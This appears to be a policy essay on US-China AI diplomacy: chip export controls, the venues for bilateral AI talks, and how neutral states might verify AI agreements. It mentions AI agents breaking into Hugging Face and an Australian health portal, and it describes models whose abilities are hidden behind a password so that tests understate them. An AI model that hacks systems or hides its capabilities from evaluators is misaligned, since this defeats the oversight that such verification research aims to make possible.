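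One objection is that the United States itself allows some advanced chips to be sold to China. The terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January limit shipments of each product to half the volume sold to American customers and require the buyer to screen remote users. Malaysia might well ask why it should turn away Chinese tenants while Nvidia can sell to Chinese buyers. A decent answer is that licensed sales let Washington limit volume and obtain some information, which unregulated renting did not. But that is a reason to license Chinese customers rather than exclude them.

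The case for preserving choice rests largely on how often American policy has changed. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington announced quotas for most of the world, dropped them, and then imposed licences on five countries and new limits on renting. In 2025 it also required licences to export one of Nvidia's less powerful chips to China, then reversed itself. Brookings recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity and bargaining power to prevent dependence from turning into subordination. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that if governments present AI as a choice between blocs, poorer states with little capacity may come to believe that choosing one is their only option.

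Independence in AI is expensive, and for chips it is mostly unattainable. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings praises as a promising start, has 44 investors but still plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Choice is more realistic with data and models, because a country can keep its data portable and switch between models.

The two cases conflict less than their supporters suggest. Preventing Chinese companies from secretly renting thousands of chips requires customer checks and honest customs declarations, but a government can do this without leaving a Chinese-led organisation, giving up open-weight models or refusing to host Chinese diplomats. Singapore's policy of policing its own companies without adopting American law is close to this, and is probably the most defensible form of hedging available. The policy is weakest on enforcement. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a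 Singapore-based data centre company, of smuggling controlled chips, and Singapore has been investigating the company since early 2025.

Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that Singapore and Malaysia can keep this position. He told Okun and Viterale that Washington's message is that buyers of advanced American chips "can't have Chinese customers, period". The November rule is milder, since it allows rentals below the threshold and requires case-by-case licensing for larger ones. But he expects compliance to get harder until the two countries have to choose. Four more chip security bills were awaiting a vote in Congress.

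## Who convenes AI talks and carries messages between Washington and Beijing

Export controls also dominated the first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, although the American delegation had come to discuss something else. The two governments have discussed AI several times since, mostly in the United States or China.

### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which included science and industry officials. The Americans wanted to compare views on the risks of very capable systems, including the risk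 that people lose control of them. They had said beforehand that they would not negotiate their technology policies.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that it had objected to American restrictions and wanted AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He may be right, but the former officials who describe the talks on the record are American. A Chinese delegate might reply that it made little sense to discuss limits on frontier AI with the country that was withholding the chips needed to build it.

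The venue worked as intended, since both delegations came and neither lost face by attending. A Swiss mediator could have done little to help. Washington had ruled out the one concession Beijing wanted, so the two sides had little to trade, unlike the two blocs at the Geneva drafting talks in 1974. Both sides had also stated their positions in public, so neither needed a go-between to learn the other's.

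Six months later Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither was known to want to hand that decision to a machine. Sullivan still valued the agreement as a first sign that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. Peru was hosting a regional summit at the time but played no visible part in the agreement.

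### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. At that summit, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI talks. Two months later, they had announced few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

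The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "in November". Unlike the United States and Iran in 1981, Washington and Beijing produced parallel texts without a mediator.

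They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. That had already happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

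Bessent described the agenda for the next talks in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Such a rule would go much further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons if both armed forces followed it.

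Bessent's account is so far the main evidence of the agreement. No written statement released after the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In the same article, Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. Neither government has answered that or explained how anyone would check compliance.

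The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue would be held on 27 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a result. The two countries' militaries have been in more regular contact. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

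Only one of the official bilateral meetings on AI described here, the one in Geneva, took place in a neutral state, and Switzerland hosted it but did not mediate. In 2026 no third government is known to have drafted a text for the two powers or carried their messages about AI. In 1971 Nixon needed Pakistan to carry messages because he had no embassy in Beijing. Trump has an ambassador there, a treasury secretary who negotiates directly with the vice-premier, and four meetings with Xi planned or held in one year.

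### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gave China part of what it had asked for in Geneva. The United States and China had co-sponsored each other's Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, but the American position hardened under Trump. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against them.

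The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. In a preliminary report available to the delegates, the scientific panel found that the world lacked robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents. The panel also counted more than forty types of governance instrument and described AI governance as largely voluntary.

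The main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot bind the United States or China and will be most useful to other countries. The paper describes no bargain between the two powers in Geneva.

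Costa Rica's list could still be useful to Washington and Beijing. An incident channel works only if both sides define a serious incident the same way, and they have not announced a shared definition. They could borrow one that a wider group had drafted, so neither would have to accept the other's proposal.

### Summits in allied and nonaligned capitals

The United States and China have also met at a series of international AI summits. Both signed the declaration at the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States refused. A year later in New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration along with more than eighty other countries.

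India could reasonably call the New Delhi declaration a success, because both the United States and China endorsed it, a year after France had failed to get both to sign a joint text. But the declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, repeated at the summit that Washington rejected global governance of AI. Because so many governments could accept the declaration without changing their policies, it is weak evidence that the Americans and Chinese negotiated with each other.

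Switzerland plans to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its neutrality may reassure some governments, but past summits give little reason to expect neutrality to decide the outcome. Britain and France, which both hosted earlier summits, belong to NATO. China signed the declarations at both summits, but the United States signed only Britain's. The main change between the two summits was the new administration in Washington.

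A separate series of meetings on military AI has also had mixed results. The United States and China both endorsed a statement in The Hague in 2023, but neither signed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China is still willing to work with NATO members on the subject. In 2026 its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart jointly backed multilateral governance of military AI and a UN role, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

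### Scientists in the same room

Singapore came closer to the drafting that neutral states did during the Cold War. In April 2025 its government brought together more than a hundred AI researchers and officials, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities published in May.

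The Consensus divides the work into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors would benefit from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The participants produced this joint text when their governments were holding no official AI talks. They were not negotiating for their governments, and nobody promised to fund or adopt anything.

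Singapore was a sensible host because it has close relations with both the United States and China, and because many researchers were already there for a large machine-learning conference, which may have mattered as much as the diplomatic ties.

Unofficial dialogues are smaller and usually private. The Financial Times reported that a private mediation group arranged meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 between Chinese experts and three AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere. The White House and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. They came shortly before Biden and Xi authorised the official talks and may have helped officials prepare, though the timing alone does not show that.

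Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the 2024 Beijing meeting, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. None of the four meetings took place in a neutral state, and the scientists seem to have been content to take turns hosting each other.

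A third dialogue, on AI and national security, has continued for about seven years while official talks started, lapsed and started again. R. David Edelman, an American participant, discusses it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), along with the two sides' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Participants can explore ideas that officials would find risky to raise, but they cannot commit anyone to an alert system.

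### What direct talks leave undone

The record since May 2026 strongly supports the claim that Washington and Beijing can manage without neutral hosts and messengers. It also fits Fey and Ramsay's theorem that a mediator with no information or leverage of its own adds nothing when rivals can talk freely.

An American official who wants to know what worries Chinese regulators learns more from questioning them than from reading a summary by a Swiss diplomat or any other go-between. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going". Chinese officials presumably use direct talks in the same way.

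The results are thin, however. The two governments have announced a dialogue and a channel, but no threshold for using the channel and no joint text on military AI. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official quoted earlier on chip sales, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. If he is right, a neutral convener could not have obtained much more. The two armed forces have also been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but the South China Morning Post attributed its slow progress to differing views within the American administration, which a mediator could do little to resolve.

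If both governments want a working incident channel but neither likes the other's definitions, the situation would be more like 1974, and a trusted drafter could collect each side's objections in private and suggest a threshold. There is no public sign that anyone has been asked to do this, so the case for neutral drafting in AI remains a reasonable extrapolation from the Cold War.

A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals, and a warning sent only between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily have reached Canberra. Other countries have started arranging their own contacts. Days after Australia and Singapore signed the American-led San Francisco declaration on AI supply chains, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. Singapore's prime minister discussed AI cooperation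 in healthcare and manufacturing with Chinese leaders at about the same time, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Australia is an American ally, but bloc membership has not stopped it from opening a line to Beijing. That line could one day carry messages for Washington, which does not need it for now.

### When contact breaks off

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump meant this as reassurance, but it also shows how much direct contact between Washington and Beijing depends on two people. The AI dialogue is also tied to the trade negotiations. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new tariff dispute could easily stop the AI talks.

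Beijing has suspended contacts with Washington before. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, provided the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

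The period from the Lima agreement in November 2024 to the Beijing summit in May 2026 is a rough test of whether other forums matter when official AI talks stop. Researchers continued to meet, Singapore produced its Consensus, and both governments endorsed India's declaration. But neither government is known to have used any of these forums to negotiate with the other about AI. When official talks resumed, the immediate cause was alarm over Mythos.

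Years of unofficial meetings may have helped officials in both capitals understand that alarm. This would be hard to prove, since advisers rarely record which conversation persuaded them. The forums kept people in contact and supplied ideas, but they did not replace official talks.

The gap was also a fairly mild test, because Washington and Beijing never stopped speaking. They negotiated over tariffs throughout 2025, several times in third countries, and could have added AI to the agenda whenever they wanted. A crisis over Taiwan in which China stopped answering American calls would be a much harder test. A government that breaks off contact usually wants to send a signal, so it might at first turn down a neutral country's invitation. Later it might accept one more easily than an American invitation, because it could resume talks without appearing to give in. Switzerland's long service in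 Tehran suggests that a third party is most useful when two governments have few other ways to communicate.

### A standing meeting in Switzerland

Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, has proposed making the talks less dependent on summits by having American and Chinese officials meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably in Geneva. Working groups would continue between meetings. Bessent and He would lead the delegations and attend at least two of the meetings in person. Each meeting would last two days, with separate sessions for senior leaders, for officials from several ministries and for technical experts. Bishop wrote the proposal with OpenAI's Astra model, arguing that AI should have a say in talks about AI.

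He wants China's delegation to include the armed forces and the security ministries, because civilian regulators could not discuss some of the gravest risks. Some sessions would be confidential or classified. Switzerland would only provide the venue. A fixed calendar seems more valuable than the location, since officials could prepare for a meeting months ahead and would need an excuse to cancel it. Meeting in Geneva would help prevent quarrels over whose turn it is to host. Classified talks on nuclear command would need secure communications, and the Crypto AG affair is a good reason for both delegations to bring their own equipment.

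Trump's objections to regulation do not rule out such meetings. In Shenzhen he told the regional summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the same trip he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The two statements are easier to reconcile if Trump mainly objects to international bodies setting rules for American companies. He might then accept Geneva as a place to meet Xi's officials while rejecting a UN process there. Bishop doubts that the politics in either country will allow his plan.

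## Who could test and verify AI claims for rivals

If American and Chinese officials agreed to limit frontier AI, each government would want evidence that the other was complying. Researchers have designed several ways to collect it, most of which rely more on equipment than on trusted outsiders. But the most detailed one also needs a data centre on neutral ground.

### Testing models and checking data centres

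A government can test a rival's AI model by giving it tasks and measuring how well it does them. It can also check what the rival's data centres have been computing, for example to make sure that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats these as separate goals. A data centre's records do not show how dangerous the resulting model is, and a test of one model cannot reveal another that the developer trained in secret.

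The tester of a rival's model has to know that the developer supplied the right model. The developer will not want to hand it over, and the tester will not want to reveal its questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, could protect both. The chip runs only code that both sides have approved, on data that neither can read, so they learn only the score. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

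Even a secure test can give the wrong answer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that a developer could lock some of a model's abilities behind a password. A strong model that nobody has unlocked might then score as low as a weak one. The chemists who analysed the liquid in the bomb from Iran did not have to consider whether it would behave differently during a test.

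Checking data centres looks more promising because inspectors can start by counting chips, and one company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

### From declaration to verdict

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme meant to work even between rivals that use AI for secret military work. Before the scheme starts, the rival's inspectors check which chips a data centre holds and how they are connected. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering, and the inspectors return at random or when the operator replaces equipment. A neutral country could supply the inspectors, but the two powers could probably manage without one, since American and Soviet teams inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, and most seals and tamper sensors reveal nothing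 about what a chip is computing.

The operator then declares what its chips have done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would ban training runs using more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) operations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models of that time. At half its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 chip would need about 556,000 hours for a run of that size. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator could therefore break the rule using less than 8 per cent of those hours, and would have to account for more than 92 per cent of them to show that it did not.

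A neutral state adds nothing to this declaration, since the operator has to write it and the rival will doubt it anyway. The rival needs evidence the operator cannot alter later. Devices in the data centre produce "cryptographic commitments", short codes calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but if the operator later presents different data, the code will not match. The rival receives these codes during the work and keeps them.

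The AI chips themselves can produce the codes, using confidential computing. This is the quicker option because some chips already have the feature. But nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones, so Beijing would have to trust much of what Nvidia said about them. The alternative is to put separate devices on the cables between groups of chips. These devices can use older and simpler electronics, which both sides could test or even manufacture together.

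A neutral equipment supplier might help here. A rival that built the device could hide a transmitter in it, and an operator that built it could make it produce false codes. Harack and colleagues suggest installing one device from each side and having both calculate the same codes, perhaps with a third device from a credible outsider. If the first two disagreed, the third would usually show which was wrong. Both powers would still have to inspect the neutral device, because a supplier can seem neutral to its customers without being neutral, as Crypto AG did.

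Next, the operator sends the original data, encrypted, to a restricted data centre. Computers there compare the data with the codes, then run the rival's secret tests to see whether the work obeyed the rule. They need not examine all of it, and Scher and Thiergart describe repeating only part of the declared work. In the example above, suppose that false records cover 8 per cent of the month's work, that all records are the same length and that a check always exposes a false one. Fifty random checks would then have about a 98 per cent chance of finding a false record. If the operator spread the run over ten data centres of that size, fifty checks in total would have only about a one-in-three chance.

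A neutral state would add the most trust by hosting the restricted data centre. The host can control which people and equipment go in, and could seize the centre. The rival would therefore suspect rigged results if it were in the operator's country, and the operator would fear for its secrets if it were in the rival's. Harack and colleagues conclude that a neutral state might be one of the best places for it. Both rivals would limit the host's control by guarding the centre, approving everything that entered or left, and perhaps keeping the right to wipe its computers. They could also build several centres in different countries, so that no host could demand concessions by threatening to close one. The host would need little AI expertise, but it would have to let American and Chinese security staff work side by side on its territory for years.

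The operators of the facility release only the verdict and then delete the data. If the automated tests give an unclear answer, a person may have to inspect the data. That person would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider letting assessors report only a yes or a no, and banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation. An assessor from a neutral country would face fewer requests at home for the secrets, but would need enough skill to understand them.

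The rivals do not strictly need an arbiter, because both see the test result. But a government that got a bad result would probably blame the test, and a panel that both sides had accepted in advance could then order a repeat at a second site. The panel could not make anyone comply, as India found when it had the casting vote in Indochina.

### What the scheme would miss

The scheme on its own cannot verify work in which a model uses the internet or other outside tools, because data can enter and leave through them. This is a serious gap, since companies increasingly sell AI agents that use such tools. The scheme also covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, governments would need satellite images, spies, power records and lists of chip sales, and small neutral states have few of these.

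A developer could also rent chips abroad, as the UN advisers point out. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss the Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia. Nonaligned governments would therefore have to open their own data centres to inspection, even if nobody asked them to act as testers.

Armed forces are unlikely to reveal where their computers are, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container at a joint facility and seal it, and its owner would then move it to a secret location while sensors inside kept reporting. A rival might still find it by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reaction. They call the container scheme highly speculative. It could give a neutral host a second job, because both armies would have to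 be willing to send their equipment to the joint facility.

They also raise a more ambitious use of neutral territory, in which the rivals would gradually move some of the computers they use to develop AI there. Inspectors could then check the work on site, and a government that abandoned the agreement would risk losing those computers. Harack and colleagues argue that a centre used only for verification would give its host little power, but that seems less true of a centre full of chips that both sides need for their own research.

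### How soon, and at what price

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make verification politically workable at a few key data centres in about a year, and that stronger systems covering more computing power would probably take one to three years of intense effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI weapons, where governments would have to reveal how they fight.

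Those dates depend on the neutral data centre, and the study acknowledges that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build it, because experts do not believe that any civilian AI data centre could currently withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Letting two hostile governments monitor the building makes it harder to secure. A year may be enough to install equipment at a few sites, but is optimistic for equipment that both armies would trust.

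The UN advisers report a much wider range of expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could use, from "tens of millions of dollars and two years" to "total impossibility". This suggests the experts disagree about whether the security problem can be solved, not just about how much work remains.

About fifteen engineers worldwide work on AI verification full time, and developers have spent less than £15 million on technical research aimed at international agreements, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, an August 2026 article by tomsmilton. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds verification tools, and wants the British government to invest, so these estimates support his case. If they are even roughly right, though, a small country could become a leader in the field for the price of a modest laboratory.

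Governments could start sooner with simpler methods if they allowed more access. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Engineers from both powers could examine the cables without reading any of the operator's code, so this method needs neither a neutral laboratory nor a new kind of chip.

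### Leaving the neutrals out

The UN advisers say verification hardware is particularly attractive where it is hard to find an auditor that everyone trusts. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead an executive council, and each country carries out its own verification with the council's support. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At half speed, sixteen H100s would need about four years for a banned training run. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

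The main advantage of the two powers inspecting each other is that neither has to rely on a third country's word. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1988, when they took measurements at each other's nuclear test sites. If the two governments are willing to admit each other's inspectors, a neutral inspector would mostly add another person to train and vet.

But Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and a halt would have to cover every country with enough chips. Brazil or Malaysia might well resent American and Chinese inspectors in its data centres, particularly if they answered to two governments that sell AI. Neutral inspectors could be more useful there than in the two powers' own facilities. Direct inspection also does not show how to check the content of secret work without revealing it to the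 rival, the problem the restricted data centre is meant to solve.

### Influence through certificates

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) argues that AI's opacity gives technically able states between the United States and China a chance to gain influence. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep its details secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without knowing exactly how a medicine works. If the United States and China cannot check each other's systems, a third state with credible institutions can certify them and translate between the two sets of rules. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

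South Korea fits the theory least well. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Tran attributes this to South Korea's importance in the chip industry and its skill in delaying a choice between the two powers. It had good reason to delay, since more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. But South Korea was using its memory chip factories as leverage and did not certify anyone's AI. In mid-2025, American officials signalled that they might withdraw the waivers.

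Singapore comes closer. In 2019 it published a framework for governing AI, which industry groups have used as a template. It also tries to connect the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), international technical standards and South-East Asian data rules. Tran argues that Singapore's certificates have influence beyond its borders because much of the region's data passes through the country. That may be true for a bank choosing software, but it doesn't show that the Chinese army would accept Singapore's word about an American model.

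Tran describes India's influence over the language used to discuss AI. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, India moved the discussion away from security and towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations used similar wording. This is closer to the drafting that neutral states did at Helsinki than to testing AI claims.

None of the three cases shows one power accepting a third state's certificate for the other's frontier model, and Tran does not claim to have a complete causal theory. Tran does identify a real need for trusted auditors, but the opacity of the models makes auditing difficult too. An inspector in Singapore cannot see why a model behaves as it does any better than one in Washington can. A state with no test results of its own would be repeating what the developer told it, and Fey and Ramsay's theorem gives little reason to expect much from such a go-between.

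Better technology could also reduce the influence that Tran expects. If confidential computing becomes secure enough, China could run its own secret questions on an American model and read the score directly. It would still need a place to run the test, but would no longer need anyone to vouch for the result.

### Testers with friends

Britain's AI Security Institute has the kind of access that other testers would need. According to tomsmilton, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It has recruited technical staff from American AI developers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can supply people who know how states attack computer systems. But China would be suspicious of these ties and unlikely to accept the institute as a neutral tester, because Britain belongs to NATO and the institute needs American companies'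 permission to keep testing.

The institute also belongs to an international network of government testers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed its members as the European Union's AI Office and the institutes of ten countries. Singapore was the only one of the ten outside both the European Union and the American alliances, and neither China nor India was a member. Belfield hoped the network would grow into an international agency that monitored national AI rules and tried out data centre inspections. Only countries that met its standards would be allowed to import advanced chips. China would have trouble seeing such an agency as impartial, since it would have grown out of a group of American allies and would help decide who could buy chips.

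Singapore has the computing power, but China could object to its dependence on American chip licences. India has a large pool of AI engineers and strong software companies, though Tran notes that it does not lead in advanced hardware or frontier models. China would probably object more to its border dispute with India than to any lack of Indian skill. Switzerland may be the best placed of the neutral states to learn to test and verify AI claims, because it trained Apertus on its own supercomputer and has made fewer promises to either side.

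### Getting hold of the models

A nonaligned tester with enough chips can study China's open-weight models without permission. The leading American models are mostly closed, so the same tester would have to persuade a company, and perhaps the US government, to give it access. It would therefore know more about Chinese models than American ones, though it still could not examine a Chinese model that the developer had kept for itself or for the armed forces.

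American policy makes access less secure even for allies. Another order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 would stop British experts as well as Indian ones, unless it exempted foreign governments' testers. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill could lose access to a model during a crisis, when a rival would most want an independent opinion. An agreement giving named laboratories the right to test would be safer, though a government could still break it.

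Rivals have more reason to believe an aligned tester's warnings about its own side's models than its reassurances. If the British institute reported that an American model was dangerous, Beijing would have good reason to listen, because Britain gains little by embarrassing its ally. Beijing would have much less reason to believe a report that the model was safe. To make that report credible, the Americans would have to let Chinese engineers review the test code and add secret questions of their own. A Chinese laboratory that vouched for a Chinese model would face the same doubts in Washington and could answer them in the same way.

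Confidential computing could also make it easier for a nonaligned tester to get access, since the developer would not have to hand over the model. Washington might still refuse, because the score can be sensitive. A government that learns how well an American model breaks into computers also learns something about American cyber power. The two sides could limit this danger by agreeing in advance which results to release, perhaps only whether the model passed a threshold.

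Duplicate analysis, as with chemical weapons samples, is probably the approach to model testing most likely to satisfy both powers. An American and a Chinese institute could test the same model separately, with a Swiss or Singaporean institute giving a third opinion if they disagreed. None would have to be above suspicion, but all would need access to the same version of the model.

Countries can practise verification before any agreement exists. Between 1988 and 1990, according to tomsmilton, Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He proposes similar trials in British data centres, with teams trying to disguise forbidden training as ordinary use. Switzerland could do the same on its supercomputer and publish both the failures and the successes, much as Finland published its chemical methods long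 before inspectors needed them. American and Chinese engineers could then publicly look for weaknesses in the design, without either government first having to admit the other's inspectors.
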